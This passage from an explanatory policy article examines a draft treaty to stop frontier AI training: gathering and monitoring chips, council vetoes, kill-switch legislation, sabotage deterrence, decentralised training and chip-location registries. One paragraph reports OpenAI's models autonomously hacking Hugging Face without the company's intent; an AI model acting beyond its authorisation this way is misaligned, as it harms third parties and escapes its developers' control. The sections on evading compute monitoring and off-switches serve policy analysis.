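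Gathering the chips would also make violations easier to prove. A cluster of 5,000 chips outside the declared sites would break the treaty whatever it was running, so inspectors who found it wouldn't have to determine whether it was being used for training or inference.

Inspectors could limit what the chips at declared sites can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange gradients efficiently enough for a large training run. The limits would require only minor changes to existing technology. However, they would be less effective against training methods that need little communication between groups. Google published one such method, Decoupled DiLoCo, five months after the draft treaty proposed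 to restrict this kind of research.

If all monitoring failed, the operator could still cut power to a declared site from a single point, but this would not affect hidden clusters. The draft relies on domestic authorities to help find small hidden clusters, though those authorities might be hiding them.

### Stopping a run under the treaty

If inspectors at a declared American site noticed that a model in training had developed dangerous abilities, the technical body could order a pause. But each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto the body's decisions. Each government could therefore block an order to pause a training run in its own country.

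The rules for suspected secret sites have a similar weakness. Any country could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council has two members and decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, on whistleblowers (to whom the treaty offers asylum), and ultimately on the threat of force.

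If a pause order survived the veto, the site's host country would have to make the operator comply. The draft allows for switches in the chips that would let the council disable them remotely. But today's chips aren't secure enough for governments to depend on such controls, so someone at the site would probably have to carry out the order.

Shutting down one site would not stop copies of a finished model from running elsewhere. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and had released many of them for anyone to download. The treaty would limit further training of these models but would not try to prevent people from using them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, so their owner could run a very large model outside the monitoring system.

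Scher and colleagues accept this because they want to stop AI development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. They wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. Once a dangerous model exists, they say, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive monitoring.

### National laws on shutdowns

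A treaty would also need national laws behind it, because governments would have to enforce a stop against their own companies. The closest American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

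The bill's sponsors cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill had not become law by late November. Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before its session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

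California came close to requiring an off switch two years earlier. Its SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The shutdown would have covered training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies held by others. Operators of large clusters would also have had to be able to shut down a customer's computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

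| Measure | Who could act | What they could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies | Proposed |
| SB 1047 | The developer or cluster operator | Use a shutdown capability that the law required | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | In force |
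| Draft treaty | Technical body, subject to veto | Pause a monitored training run | Proposed |

The EU's power applies to models on the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model from that market and keep training or running it elsewhere. Like the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic, an order under the American bill would go to the company, wherever its chips were.

### Cost, sovereignty and concentrated power

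Moving small clusters would be a minor part of the treaty's cost. AI companies have built sites worth tens of billions of dollars each, largely to train models far above the limit, and would have to use them for something else. The draft's commentary acknowledges that industry and financial markets would suffer and that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI. But it argues that existing AI services could continue, that regulators could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Readers' views of this argument will depend mostly on how large they think the danger is.

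Governments would also have to admit foreign inspectors to companies' data centres and possibly to military ones. The treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, and would bar inspectors from taking data away. Arms control has precedents, including hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

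The sovereignty objection is harder to answer for other countries. They could join the treaty, but its two-member council could amend it without their consent. A country that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips from members, and one that left would have to give up its large clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues point out that members would get access to chips in return and that the council could admit more countries. They also note that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite the sanctions that followed, so strict exit rules may not keep a determined country in.

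Centralised chips and lists of AI researchers could also help an authoritarian government. But according to the commentary, the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, that power might rest with between one and ten people. More practically, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve each use of monitoring tools that can also switch chips off. This makes abuse harder, but like the council's vetoes, it also lets more people delay a real emergency stop.

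### Data centres as targets

A site with a large share of a country's chips is an attractive target. If a state or company were trying to build superintelligence, the treaty would explicitly allow members to respond with "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. They would have to try other measures first unless time was short, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat was over. A member could act without the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards.

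Scher and colleagues see this vulnerability as partly an advantage. If rivals could easily disable a country's chips, its government would have less reason to think it could break the treaty and win a race to superintelligence.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a related form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that rivals would sabotage a state that tried to gain dominance through AI. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference and escalate to cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To protect civilians, they recommend building large data centres in remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos.

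The treaty has no such rule. Its commentary argues that members could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby, and that many data centres are already close to cities. Limited harm is more plausible for a cyberattack than for an airstrike, and a strike on a power plant or substation could affect a whole region.

Building in remote areas would reduce the danger to civilians but not the temptation to attack. Ten sites are easier to destroy than a thousand, so an enemy might strike early in a crisis for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Spreading a training run across several sites would make it more likely to survive a first strike, which would help protect a country against an unjustified attack but also make sabotage a weaker deterrent.

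### Training without a central point

The treaty and the threat of sabotage both depend on someone being able to find the chips and identify who controls them. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training could remove that ability. A downloadable model is already hard to recall, but anyone who wants to run it at scale still needs specialised chips, which are too expensive for most people and are usually in data centres, where a government can intervene. In a true peer-to-peer network, contributors could train or run a model on their own chips, with no central company or server for a government to shut down. Developers of decentralised AI recognised this "no off-switch" problem but had not found a clear solution by mid-2025.

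The treaty would make such a network illegal, since it counts chips working together as one cluster however far apart they are. Enforcing that would be difficult. At the speed assumed above, eight groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to stay outside the declared sites, could together reach the 10²⁴ limit in about three months if their slow connections didn't slow them down.

Larger runs would be much harder to hide. To reach 10²⁶ operations in the same time, a network would need 800 such groups, or 12,800 H100s, and in practice more because of the slow connections. If the treaty had gathered most chips, obtaining that many outside the declared sites would be hard. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect the companies with the most chips to remain ahead and controls on chip exports to still matter. They also see benefits in decentralisation, including less concentrated power, but do not take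 a position on whether it is good overall.

### Following the chips

Governments could also track chips without moving them, by keeping a registry of who owns each chip and where it is. Officials could then add up one company's chips across all its sites.

The simplest way to check such a registry is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart also describe an automatic check, in which servers in known places send a chip a signal and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 km away. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and the check fails if someone extracts that key and uses it to answer from another location.

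Chip registries work best if they start at the factory. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. But China increasingly makes its own AI chips, so a complete registry would need Beijing's cooperation.

Scher and colleagues want chips registered and gathered because most existing chips have no secure way to prove where they are, and an owner could refuse to install new software. They cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. Once governments had such chips, they might be able to monitor them without gathering them.

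The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a limited form of location check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that exporters could comply using inspections, company attestations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing.

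In November 2026, senators were considering three chip security bills, including this one, for the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), and negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, especially to China. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March covers chips sent to a foreign country or moved within one. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects to its "periodic" inspections and argues that they should be random or at short notice, so that owners can't move chips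 before inspectors arrive. The bill would not create a register of chips inside the United States, so the government would learn nothing new from it about the clusters at New Carlisle, Memphis or Abilene.
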